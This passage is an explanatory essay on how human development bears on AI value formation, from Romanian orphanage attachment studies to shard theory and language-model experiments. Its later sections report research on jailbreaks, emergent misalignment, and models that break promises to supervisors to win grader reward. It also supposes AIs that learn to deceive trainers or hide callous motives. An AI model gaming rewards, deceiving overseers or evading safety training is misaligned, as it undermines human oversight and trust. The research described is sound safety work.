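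Before the random assignment, Charles Zeanah and colleagues had tested 95 of the institutionalized children and 50 children from ordinary families in the Strange Situation. Each institutionalized child was tested with a favourite caregiver or, if they had none, one who knew them well. Of the institutionalized children, 65% had disorganized attachment and 13% showed too little attachment behaviour to classify. The researchers also rated how fully each child had formed an attachment, whatever its quality. All the children from families got the highest rating, compared with 3% of those in institutions.

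Anna Smyke and colleagues tested the children again at 42 months.

| Group | Age when tested | Securely attached |
|---|---|---|
| In institutions, before the trial | 12–31 months | 19% |
| Living with their own families | 12–31 months | 74% |
| Assigned to remain in institutions | 42 months | 18% |
| Assigned to foster care | 42 months | 49% |
| Never in an institution | 42 months | 65% |

The ratings of how fully attachments had formed matter more for canalization than the attachment patterns do. Coders using the Strange Situation assign a pattern whenever they can, so a table of patterns can make it look as if institutionalized children had poor-quality bonds when many had hardly any bond at all. Attachment therefore forms very reliably across the range of care that families provide, from Efe camps to Sapporo apartments, but not reliably without a steady caregiver.

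At 42 months, the children assigned to foster care were almost three times as likely to be securely attached as those assigned to remain in institutions. The comparison between the two ages is less exact. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* notes that the researchers used a different coding system for the older children, which may explain why security also appears to fall among children in ordinary families.

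Children who entered foster care before about 24 months were more likely to become securely attached than those who entered later. This looks like a sensitive period, but the evidence for one is weaker than the evidence that foster care itself helps. Children were randomly assigned to foster care but not to an age of entry, and a child who moved at 28 months had also spent 18 more months in an institution than one who moved at 10 months. The effect could therefore come from the timing of the deprivation or from the amount of it. There was also no sharp cut-off, and some children who moved after 24 months formed secure attachments.

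### Romanian children adopted in England

After the Romanian government fell in 1989, families in other countries adopted many children from the institutions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 of those who came to the UK between 1990 and 1992, along with 52 children adopted within the UK before they were six months old. The Romanian children had spent up to 43 months in institutions, usually in much worse conditions than those in Bucharest a decade later.

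These adoptions were not randomized, so children might have entered an institution because they already had a disability, or left early because they were doing well. The circumstances made both less likely. *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the Romanian children entered at an average age of 0.34 months, or about ten days, when most disabilities would not yet have been obvious. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that hardly any child left before 1989, so how long a child stayed depended mostly on how old the child was when the government fell.

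*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* describes an abrupt rather than gradual increase in the risk of lasting problems once children had spent six months in institutions. Children who had spent less time there were largely unaffected, with a risk about as low as that of the British adoptees. Those who had spent longer had a much higher risk, and one of the most characteristic problems was being too friendly with strangers.

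The step at six months roughly coincides with when infants in families start to form a clear attachment. Infants may be able to do without a particular caregiver until then because the attachment system does not yet need one. But the Bucharest study can't confirm this threshold, since its youngest children were already six months old when it began. Its result at 24 months also concerns a different outcome, whether a child became secure with a foster parent, whereas the step at six months concerns a wider set of lasting problems.

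The researchers interviewed the adoptees again when they were 22 to 25. They reached 72 of the 101 who had spent more than six months in institutions, and *Early severe institutional deprivation is associated with a persistent variant* found no sign that those who dropped out had been doing better or worse at 15. Excessive friendliness was still more common among these 72 than among the other adoptees. But Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported in 2017 that 15 of the 72 had been free of the problems they studied at every assessment since childhood.

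### Two disorders with different courses

Children who have had no steady caregiver can develop two different problems. *Disinhibited Attachment Disorder in UK Adopted Children During Middle Childhood* (Kay, Green and Sharma, 2016) traces the distinction to Barbara Tizard and Judith Rees, who studied British residential nurseries where managers discouraged staff from getting close to individual children. Some of these children were withdrawn and unresponsive. Others were clingy, sought attention and were friendly with everyone, including strangers.

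Psychiatrists now call the first pattern reactive attachment disorder. A child with it rarely looks for comfort when upset and hardly responds when someone offers it. The second is disinhibited social engagement disorder, in which a child may climb onto a stranger's lap or walk off with a stranger without looking back. Both are rare, even among children who have suffered neglect.

Once children move to a family, the inhibited symptoms usually fade. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that in the Bucharest project, inhibited symptoms decreased when the child's care improved, while disinhibited symptoms fell more slowly. Other studies of foster and adopted children found that indiscriminate friendliness persisted. It declined more in children who were placed earlier. A more recent study found that both kinds of symptom tend to decline after placement, so indiscriminate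 friendliness often persists, but not always.

The capacity to form a bond therefore seems to survive a long period without use. A two-year-old who has never had a steady caregiver can still begin to seek comfort from one, much as the children without leptin responded to the hormone as soon as doctors supplied it. But leptin works at any age, whereas children who got a steady caregiver later were less likely to become securely attached.

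Caution towards strangers recovers less reliably. It normally appears at about the same age as the first attachment, just as a chick starts to avoid unfamiliar objects once it has imprinted. A child in an institution constantly sees new adults and has no familiar person to compare them with, so this caution may never develop properly. Another possibility is that the child learns to be friendly because adults reward it. With 12 children to each caregiver, a child who charms every visitor may get more attention than one who hangs back, and adults continue to smile at friendly behaviour after adoption. A third possibility is that institutional care impairs self-control in general, and excessive friendliness is one result.

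The available evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. But some of these children are securely attached to their adoptive or foster parents and still approach strangers freely, which counts against the idea that they are friendly with strangers because they lack attachments. This is one reason the American Psychiatric Association made the two conditions separate diagnoses in 2013, after treating them as forms of a single attachment disorder.

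Some of the English adoptees were still unusually open with strangers in their early twenties. They had all left Romania by the age of 43 months, so even the last to arrive had spent about 18 years outside an institution. If indiscriminate friendliness does fade with enough years in a good home, it can take longer than that.

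## The argument from human development to AI values

Nearly every child raised in a family becomes attached to someone, and most adults care what happens to at least a few other people. Several AI researchers see this reliability as a reason for optimism about alignment. The argument below combines points made by Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, though none of them presents it in exactly these steps.

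1. The genome is small, so it can't contain a list of an adult's values.
2. Genes can't attach a drive directly to a learned concept such as death or family, because they can't fix in advance which neurons will represent it.
3. Most people nevertheless come to care about others.
4. Simple rewards and ordinary learning must therefore be enough to make people care.
5. Developers can give an AI simple rewards and let it learn, so a compact specification could give an AI good values too.

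Even opponents of the argument accept that the genome is small. In an online debate with the blogger Scott Alexander about the origins of morality, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, estimated that the genetic instructions for wiring the brain take up about 7.5 megabytes. He assumed that 90% of the genome does nothing and guessed that a tenth of the rest wires the brain.

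### How rewards could turn into values

Pope and Turner's shard theory tries to explain the fourth step. It treats a value as a "shard", an influence on decisions. Past rewards build up the shard, and particular situations activate it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough smiles, the person tends to seek out the friend. The genes had to provide a liking for smiles and a way of learning from it, but no description of friendship.

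A value formed this way is different from a desire for reward. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate someone's reward circuits as strongly as possible but would also kill a beloved relative. Most people wouldn't press it, because they have learned to care about the relative. If AI systems learn in a similar way, training them with rewards need not make them want only reward. Pope adds that this doesn't show alignment is easy.

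Belrose emphasises how reliably some human motivations emerge. People everywhere feel empathy for friends, want to care for their children and want revenge on those who harm them. Belrose thinks an anthropologist 100,000 years ago could have predicted that these tendencies would last, because simple reward circuits keep producing them. AI developers also have advantages over parents, since they can read every connection in an artificial network, calculate how to change it, and use reward functions much too large to fit in a genome. But Belrose's list includes revenge, so a tendency can emerge reliably without being good.

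Pessimists often argue from evolution instead. Selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their goal, so an AI might likewise fail to adopt the goal that its training rewards. Pope replies that evolution shaped people's rewards and ways of learning but could not directly shape their values. Our ancestors also could not have learned to value genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. AI training changes the AI itself, as a lifetime of learning changes a person. In predicting how AI values will form, Pope once gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to evolution, but has since shifted a good deal of weight to results from machine learning.

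### Whether genes can reach a learned concept

Turner supports the second premise by asking how programmers would build an AI that values trees. Before training, they can't know which parts of the network will represent trees, so they can't write a rule that rewards the AI for each tree it believes exists. Genes similarly can't target the brain's representations of death, or of cheating on a partner, because the locations of those representations aren't predictable. Genes can only use signals that arrive at a predictable place, as a simple face detector connected to cells in the retina could.

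Turner argues against the idea that a concept ends up in roughly the same place in everyone's brain, where genes could connect a drive to it. Brain areas take on very different functions in people blind from birth, so a circuit connected to the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet they still care about people. Turner put the chance that genes connect drives to several such concepts at about 8%, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's old objections to calling behaviour innate.

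The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replies that genes can influence motivation indirectly, through the body. Animals regulated their energy, temperature and reproduction long before they had brains that could build detailed models of the world. When such brains evolved, genes could connect them to the older control systems. The brain senses the state of the body, and genes can set a target for that state, such as not being hungry. The animal then learns what helps it reach the target. Kulveit thinks this makes it fairly easy for genes to direct people towards sex or love for family.

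Hunger works roughly like this, since a mouse learns what food looks like from the relief of eating it. Concern for others is harder to explain, because no organ measures how a friend is feeling. Turner accepts much of Kulveit's account but doesn't see how bodily signals would make love for family easier to specify, though relatives are usually close enough to see and hear. Proxy matching, in which a crude detector selects a learned category, would be another indirect route. So the premise is easier to defend if it is only that genes need some intermediary, such as a sense, a bodily state or a learning process, to reach a learned concept.

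Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks Turner's reasoning would also rule out genes building spines, since genes have no access to a finished spine either. But a fly embryo's genes can respond to the protein Bicoid because it marks the head end in every normal embryo, whereas nothing marks in advance the neurons that will represent death, and a young child may not have the concept at all.

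Miller also points out that people's values are heritable, including political values (about 40%). He considers this incompatible with a theory in which a few simple rewards, the same in everyone, give rise to all other values. But genes can influence a value without specifying it. Turner draws a comparison with mathematical ability, which is heritable even though there was probably little selection for it among our ancestors. Steven Byrnes suggests that people inherit somewhat different reward functions and gradually find the opinions and ways of life that suit them, which would also explain why heritability tends to rise with age.

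Miller's evidence therefore doesn't refute Turner's claim about mechanisms, but it suggests that the rewards are less simple and less uniform than the fourth step implies. Byrnes guesses that describing the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, which is still far fewer than the millions or billions he thinks it would take to describe everything an adult likes.

### What an upbringing acts on

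Yudkowsky's main objection, in his essay *Detached Lever Fallacy* on the Read the Sequences site, is that upbringing works on children only because of machinery already in their brains. The essay takes its name from a science-fiction story in which a captain pries off a lever that makes an alien ship pass through solid objects, and expects it to do the same on his own ship. Yudkowsky thinks people make this mistake when they propose to give an AI good values by raising it with kind parents. Because every child has a brain but parenting varies, they notice only the parenting.

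His biological example is an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather. It needs the same genes for growing fur as an animal that always has a thick coat, plus genes for sensing temperature and linking that sense to its skin. If it can grow only two kinds of coat, the weather supplies one bit of information, which coat to grow, and the genes supply everything else.

Similarly, living with a goat changed which animals the fostered lambs wanted for company, but they kept the calls and climbing habits of sheep. *Endogenous Alignment* applies the point to children, arguing that punishments and rewards can teach a toddler to say "please" and not to hit because the toddler already has instincts that make this teaching work. Yudkowsky also cites the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless citizens. This is weak evidence because nobody ran a controlled comparison and Soviet citizens had many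 practical reasons to look after themselves.

A conditional response generally needs more machinery, but general learning rules are an important exception. One such rule can produce countless responses to circumstances without separate machinery for each, just as a program that can multiply any two numbers is simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13. How much must already be in place for an upbringing to have its effect therefore depends on whether the upbringing selects from a few prepared outcomes, as cold weather does, or supplies much of the content itself, as hearing a language supplies its vocabulary.

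This gives shard theorists their best answer. They claim that a kind upbringing works on a system with suitable rewards and a powerful way of learning, not on every system. If the second premise is right, those rewards can't contain ready-made detectors for abstract ideas such as fairness, so an engineer would have much less to reproduce than Yudkowsky's argument suggests. Turner adds that humans are the only known general intelligence to have developed values compatible with human ones. Anyone who thinks that learning from reward can't produce such values must explain why it does so in people but couldn't in AI.

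Alexander offered Yudkowsky an account of how ordinary learning might produce a moral rule. A child who is punished for stealing a biscuit could learn either never to steal or not to steal when someone might notice. A five-year-old is bad at judging when someone might notice, and gets caught even when stealing seems safe. The child therefore settles on never stealing, and later has no occasion to discover that the rule was stricter than necessary.

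Suppose, as an invented example, that a stolen biscuit is worth 1 unit of reward and a punishment takes away 5. If parents catch half the thefts that the child thought were safe, such a theft yields 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 units on average. If they catch only 1 in 20, it yields 1 − 0.05 × 5 = +0.75. A child who is caught half the time learns not to steal, while one who is rarely caught learns to steal when it seems safe. On Alexander's account, then, honesty depends on being punished while still young and clumsy. An AI that could already deceive its trainers might not learn honesty from the same punishments.

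Byrnes (2025) describes the same problem in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*. A reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying.

Yudkowsky rejected Alexander's account because he thinks people have built-in machinery for dealing with cheats. In one kind of logic puzzle, people do better when they have to catch someone breaking a social rule than when the same problem concerns letters and numbers. This suggests that some reasoning about cheats is specialised, but it doesn't show that children need special machinery to learn not to steal. Yudkowsky also argued that copying human morality into an AI would require more than a child's experiences, because evolution had already shaped the child's brain through a separate process. Current AI training does both the shaping and the teaching in a single process.

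### Short specifications and easy ones to find

Even if a small set of rewards is enough, developers would still have to find it. A 1,000-bit specification is only 125 bytes, shorter than many text messages. But there are 2<sup>1000</sup> specifications of that length, so a random guess has about a 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> chance of hitting a particular one. A computer that had made a billion billion guesses per second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found it.

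What matters is therefore the share of possible specifications that would give acceptable results. The figures below are illustrative.

| Which 1,000-bit specifications are acceptable | Share of the total | Random guesses needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 2<sup>−1000</sup> | 10<sup>301</sup> |
| One, and all those that differ from it in up to 10 bits | 2<sup>−922</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>277</sup> |
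| All those with the right values in 10 particular bits | 2<sup>−10</sup> | 1,024 |

All three rows concern equally short specifications, but only the last would be easy to find by guessing. Developers also don't guess at random. If *q*(*s*) is the probability that they write specification *s*, their chance of success is

*P* = Σ *q*(*s*),

summed over the acceptable specifications. Knowledge of how rewards shape learning can raise this probability enormously, and ignorance or wishful thinking can lower it. A tiny error may also be enough to reverse the result. Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, it becomes very good at winning, and with the signs swapped it becomes very good at losing.

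In the second row of the table, nearly every specification chosen at random would fail, but a researcher who started from the working one and changed up to 10 bits would always get an acceptable result, and might conclude that good outcomes are easy to get. The biological evidence on canalization also comes from small changes to a working design, one that selection has already tuned. Examples are the removal of one copy of the fly's Hsp90 gene and the loss of 0.05% of a person's genome in Williams syndrome. Similarly, the segment genes in a normal fly embryo start in the right basin because earlier genes put them there.

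Reliable human development is good evidence that a compact specification for caring about others exists, but weak evidence about how common such specifications are. There could be many others that are very different from the human one. To find out, researchers need to test systems that did not start with human genes, for example by running experiments on language models.

Feedback can make the search much easier. If a test showed how many of the 1,000 bits were right, a developer could flip one bit at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and find the answer within 1,001 tests. Natural selection had cruder feedback from the survival and reproduction of countless animals. Belrose is optimistic largely because developers can test an AI, correct it and test it again. But they need a test that distinguishes good values from good behaviour under observation, and they need to be able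 to recover from their mistakes.

### Whether kindness was an accident

*Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to think acceptable specifications are rare. It suggests that our ancestors needed to predict one another, and that the easiest way for this ability to evolve was for each of them to use their own brain as a model of someone else's. On this account, people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe because the brain separates self from other imperfectly. The supplement presents this as a guess and an oversimplification.

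An AI could not use this shortcut in the same way. It has no toes and no pain, and its network doesn't begin as a copy of a human brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. It could learn to predict pain very accurately without finding it unpleasant. The supplement also describes hypothetical intelligent aliens that evolved a precise sense of kinship, perhaps distinguishing relatives who share 50% of their genes from those who share 12.5%. They might cooperate well with each other without ever developing a general kindness that could extend to strangers.

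Human values also depend on accidents of cultural history. The supplement argues that the Christian belief in equality before God helped to end slavery, and that people might not have come to value everyone equally if history had gone differently. Raising an AI in a good culture might not help it develop good values, since another species would have reacted differently to the same ideas and events. We can't tell from a single history how many other paths were possible, but it also gives us little reason to assume that moral progress was inevitable.

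The supplement also treats differences between people as a bad sign, because an engineer wants the same result every time. Suppose each training run had a 1.2% chance of producing a callous AI, which is the stricter estimate of the rate of psychopathy among adults. The chance of at least one callous system would be 11% in ten independent runs (1 − 0.988<sup>10</sup>) and 45% in fifty. Developers could discard a callous system if they recognised it, but a capable one might hide its motives, and developers might already have made many copies of it. Human disagreement is less worrying when it concerns facts. The supplement notes that legislators with different outlooks could agree to restrict leaded petrol once they knew that it damaged children's brains.

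Even if human kindness was an accident, a safe AI may not need it. The supplement compares minds to arms. Robot arms work without the blood that human arms need, so it would be a mistake to expect an AI to have human feelings just because people do. The same comparison suggests that safe behaviour might not require human feelings. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. It acknowledges that this leaves familiar problems unsolved, such as an AI that pursues a harmful goal by any route its principles fail to rule out.

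### Rewards for sympathy and approval

Byrnes takes a middle position. He agrees that human kindness depends on particular machinery but hopes to learn enough about it to build something similar. Adam Marblestone likewise argues in Asterisk that some of the most useful ideas for alignment will come from studying how the steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines a powerful AI that learns much as the human cortex does but is ruthless. Its programmers want to know what reward function to give it. He proposes starting from four human social rewards, which he thinks come from two closely related brain mechanisms.

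| | Response to the other person's feelings in general | Response to the other person's feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: a friend's happiness feels good and a friend's suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: being liked by a friend feels good and being disliked feels bad |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: an enemy's suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: annoying an enemy feels good |

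According to Byrnes's *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Approval Reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. It later extends to imagined audiences, and he thinks it produces pride, a self-image and a wish to follow social norms.

Byrnes would leave the two rewards involving enemies out of an AI, perhaps by making it treat everyone as a friend. But he warns that understanding another person's spite might require some capacity to feel it. He also thinks Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself, because an AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward would push against this by making the AI want to respect people's preferences. The balance would depend on the strength of each reward, and nobody knows how strong each should be.

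Sympathy also needs an object. Byrnes thinks people have simple built-in detectors for other people that respond to faces, ways of walking, speech and soft touch. Because these cues are only proxies, a person may feel nothing for someone who is suffering, or may feel sympathy for a teddy bear. Who or what people sympathize with also depends on experience and motive. Some people start to care about bees because their friends do, and others ignore suffering because it is unpleasant to think about.

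An AI whose sympathy did not extend to people might treat them as most people treat bacteria, and one whose sympathy extended to teddy bears might spend resources on them that people need. Software can already recognise faces and speech, so crude detectors would be easy to build. Controlling what the AI learns to care about from them is harder. Byrnes is inclined to make the AI care specifically about people, and to rely on people's concern for animals to protect animals.

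### Decency without equals

People usually live among others who can criticise, shame or punish them, but a superintelligent AI might not. Byrnes presents an argument between an optimist and a pessimist about whether decency would survive such a difference in power.

Byrnes's pessimist thinks Approval Reward keeps people decent largely because others might find them out. When Byrnes himself is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans with practically no chance of being caught, so imagining it would no longer be a restraint. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into giving it, or alter their brains so that they could admire it even more. The pessimist adds that people often go wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others, which suggests that even sincere pride needs occasional correction from outside.

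His optimist replies that pride can work without a real audience. Some people try to live up to what Jesus, or even a cartoon character, would think of them, and they can't gain that approval by brainwashing anyone. Byrnes also worries about being caught in a lie when the listener wouldn't mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them in public. His honesty seems to depend more on the kind of person he wants to be than on fear of disapproval. The optimist points out that Lee Kuan Yew had great power in Singapore for 30 years and stayed "pretty sane and humble". If human decency needs occasional correction, designers might be able to find the mechanism that creates this need and change it in an AI.

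Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the system develops in the right way. Neither side has strong evidence. Introspection is a poor guide to how someone would behave with overwhelming power, and even Lee's power had limits. The expected environment of human social drives may include other people's ability to object or retaliate, so the reliability of these drives in ordinary life doesn't show that they would work without it.

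The two sides also disagree about what would happen in the long run. The pessimist fears that an AI's desire to increase pleasure would slowly wear down its respect for social norms, perhaps by changing the norms themselves. The optimist expects an AI that valued those norms to notice the drift and prevent it. Byrnes no longer thinks this problem is unsolvable in principle, but he expects the balance to be hard to get right.

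Byrnes is also unsure how to make an AI take pride in honesty. It might admire honest people and want their approval, but it could win that approval by only seeming honest, which is probably easier, so it may learn to do that instead. He prefers to begin with something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and take pride in being one of them. Similarly, an AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might become proud of finding the truth and sharing it. Byrnes thinks this happened to him, though he admits that the mechanism is hazy and the plan looks convoluted. His pessimist doubts that anything so complicated would remain stable in new conditions, while his optimist takes the complexity as a sign that there may be simpler solutions not yet found.

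Developers would also have to decide when to stop training the AI's sense of right and wrong, a choice that resembles the closing of a sensitive period. If they continue, the AI may eventually reach situations where the training signals no longer match what the developers intended. If they stop, the AI will keep learning about the world, and its earlier moral lessons may no longer mean what they once did. Byrnes leans towards continuing, because human values also keep changing in response to new experience.

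Byrnes expects even his favourite plan to fail, but he considers the alternatives worse. Since some adults are much more honest and considerate than others, he next wants to study how differences in people's innate drives lead to such different characters.

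## Language models given a short written account of good values

Byrnes's proposals are for a kind of AI that nobody has built yet. Companies already give language models a different kind of compact specification, a written description of the character they want the models to have.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. At this stage it can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well. In post-training, developers then train it towards one character, usually a helpful assistant.

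Anthropic calls its written account of good values a constitution. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, the 2022 version was a list of principles to sample from during training. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began generating descriptions of a "soul document" that the company had never announced, and a researcher extracted long passages of it from a model. The document explains who Claude should be and why, and Anthropic confirmed training models to adhere to it.

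OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and the company tests how well its models comply with it.

### How far the document resembles a genome

Such a document is much smaller than the model it shapes. A text of 30,000 words takes up about 180 kilobytes, while a model with 6.9 billion connection weights, at 2 bytes each, takes up 13.8 gigabytes, or about 77,000 times as much. Like a genome, the document depends on a lot of experience to fill in what it leaves out.

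The comparison fails on where the values come from. A genome can't refer to honesty, because the brain it builds doesn't have that concept yet, but Anthropic and OpenAI can write the word because the model has already learned the concept from many people's writing. Turner's problem of attaching a drive to a concept whose location is unpredictable is also less serious here, since training adjusts whichever weights affect the behaviour.

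A short constitution is weak evidence that good values need only a short specification, because pretraining text already includes descriptions of nearly every human value. A small research model is typically pretrained on about half a trillion words and word fragments, or about 2 terabytes of text. The constitution may mostly select among characters the model learned from that text, much as cold weather can trigger a thick coat that an animal's genes already make possible.

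Many of a child's drives are in place before most of its learning, whereas a language model learns about the world first and acquires its assistant character afterwards. The document changes a model only through the examples and rewards that developers base on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers closely check how each trait changes the model's behaviour, so their judgement is part of the specification.

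### Repeating the same training

The closest test of canalization would be to train many models on the same constitution with different random seeds, train others on reworded versions, and compare the models' values. A random seed is a number that determines the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.

Few researchers have done anything like this. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare because training is expensive. Comparisons of whole specifications seem rarer still. Maiya and colleagues have a usable method, mentioned in a discussion under *A list of research directions in character training*, but they tried it only on models with 4 to 8 billion weights, and for character traits rather than full specifications.

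The best substitute concerns a single behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used three models pretrained on each of 25 collections of text. They ran the same safety training twice, separately, from each of these 75 models, which produced 150 safety-trained models. They then tested how often each one complied with 3,212 harmful requests, all disguised to get past its safety training.

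Two models from the same pretraining run complied with nearly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same text, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the text also differed. When the researchers repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the new models resembled those from the original run barely more than models from other seeds did. Tiny hardware differences were apparently enough to change the result of training.

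The text mattered more for how often a model complied overall. It accounted for 49% of the variation in that rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, though all three estimates are imprecise.

The models all tended to refuse the plainest harmful requests, so their differences stayed hidden until someone disguised the request, much like cryptic genetic variation. These differences limit what a developer can learn from testing one model. The most effective of 91 disguises against one model was also the most effective against another in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the text.

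These models had at most a billion weights, and larger ones may turn out more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the word predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But similar predictions about ordinary text don't guarantee similar values.

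### Changed pretraining text

Stories about rogue AI are common in pretraining text, and they might teach a model that AIs behave this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion weights on different text. They removed most discussion of AI from one model's text. To the text for two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

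They then gave each model thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. One question asks whether an AI designing its successor should make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned answers, situations covered | Misaligned answers, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
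| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All the models then had the same post-training, which did not erase the difference between them. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included examples of well-behaved AI. Adding those examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so they did not have to come early.

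Bad examples had less lasting effect. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents showing misbehaviour gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text, though adding such documents in other ways did cause lasting harm.

Tice and colleagues measured their uncertainty by varying the wording of the prompts, not by repeating the training. Separate training runs can differ enough that the rise from 45% to 51% might be chance, but the fall to 9% probably isn't. The questions also test only which action a model picks in its answer, and it may act differently with real tools and a real task.

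### Further training on narrow data

A small amount of further training can change a model's whole character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues, followed by other groups, found that models trained to misbehave in one narrow way, such as by writing insecure code, could begin giving harmful advice or deceiving people about unrelated matters. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A common explanation is that the narrow training selects a harmful persona that the model can already produce. If so, the same flexibility that lets a short document give a model a good character also makes it easy to give the model a bad one.

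Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tried to make good behavior spread in the same way. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. In 5% of this training, they rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. On 44 of 53 other tests, the resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When they used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a smaller set of tests. So the gain came from what they rewarded and not just from the subject matter of the conversations.

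A list of 15 traits improved behaviour well outside the training examples, which is the most encouraging result for the idea of a short specification. The OpenAI team then trained models to give bad medical advice.

| Test | Change in score without trait training | Change in score with trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Medical answers (HealthBench) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
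| Questions about alignment | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

Both models gave worse medical answers, but the damage spread much less in the model with trait training. The comparison is not quite fair, because the other model had skipped this stage of reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the trait-trained model harder to change.

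A better-matched experiment used prompts instead of training. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinarily trained model's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt to act as a careful adviser raised both scores by about 0.09. The trait training had therefore made the model harder to push towards harm, but not towards good behaviour.

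Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further training made models more harmful in every case tested. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. In the most extreme case, the same training could produce a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on examples of good behaviour can also make models misaligned, a result that held across four models and three subjects.

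Some learned preferences are hard to remove. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on different mixtures of survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans. Further training on a roughly balanced set of example answers brought every model back to neutral. But when the researchers used the same balanced mixture to train models to prefer one answer over another, the models stayed close to their original political leanings.

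Liu and colleagues also found that models with the same politics could differ in how firmly they held them, which a survey of their opinions would not have revealed. Some models that ended up Republican had been Republican since the first stage of training, while others had been neutral at that stage. When the researchers tried to override their answers, the first group changed 2% of them and the second group changed 10%.

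Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that models resist further training and tend to drift back to what they learned in pretraining. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) found in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours from pretraining. The drift back resembles Waddington's homeorhesis, but the model returns to a path set by its pretraining text, not by its constitution.

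### Reward pressure

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to pursue a high score. The grader is usually another program, and as long as it rewards helpfulness, a model that aims for a high score will behave just like one that aims to help people.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on artificial documents that made opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

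The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so sensitivity to the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The trend was weaker on some other tests. OpenAI did not release these versions, and safety training might have limited the effect in the models it did release.

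Biologists have a formula that helps explain how such a habit can spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, the change over one round is

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*,

where *z* is how much of the trait each answer has, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The trait need not earn any reward itself. It only has to be more common in answers that do.

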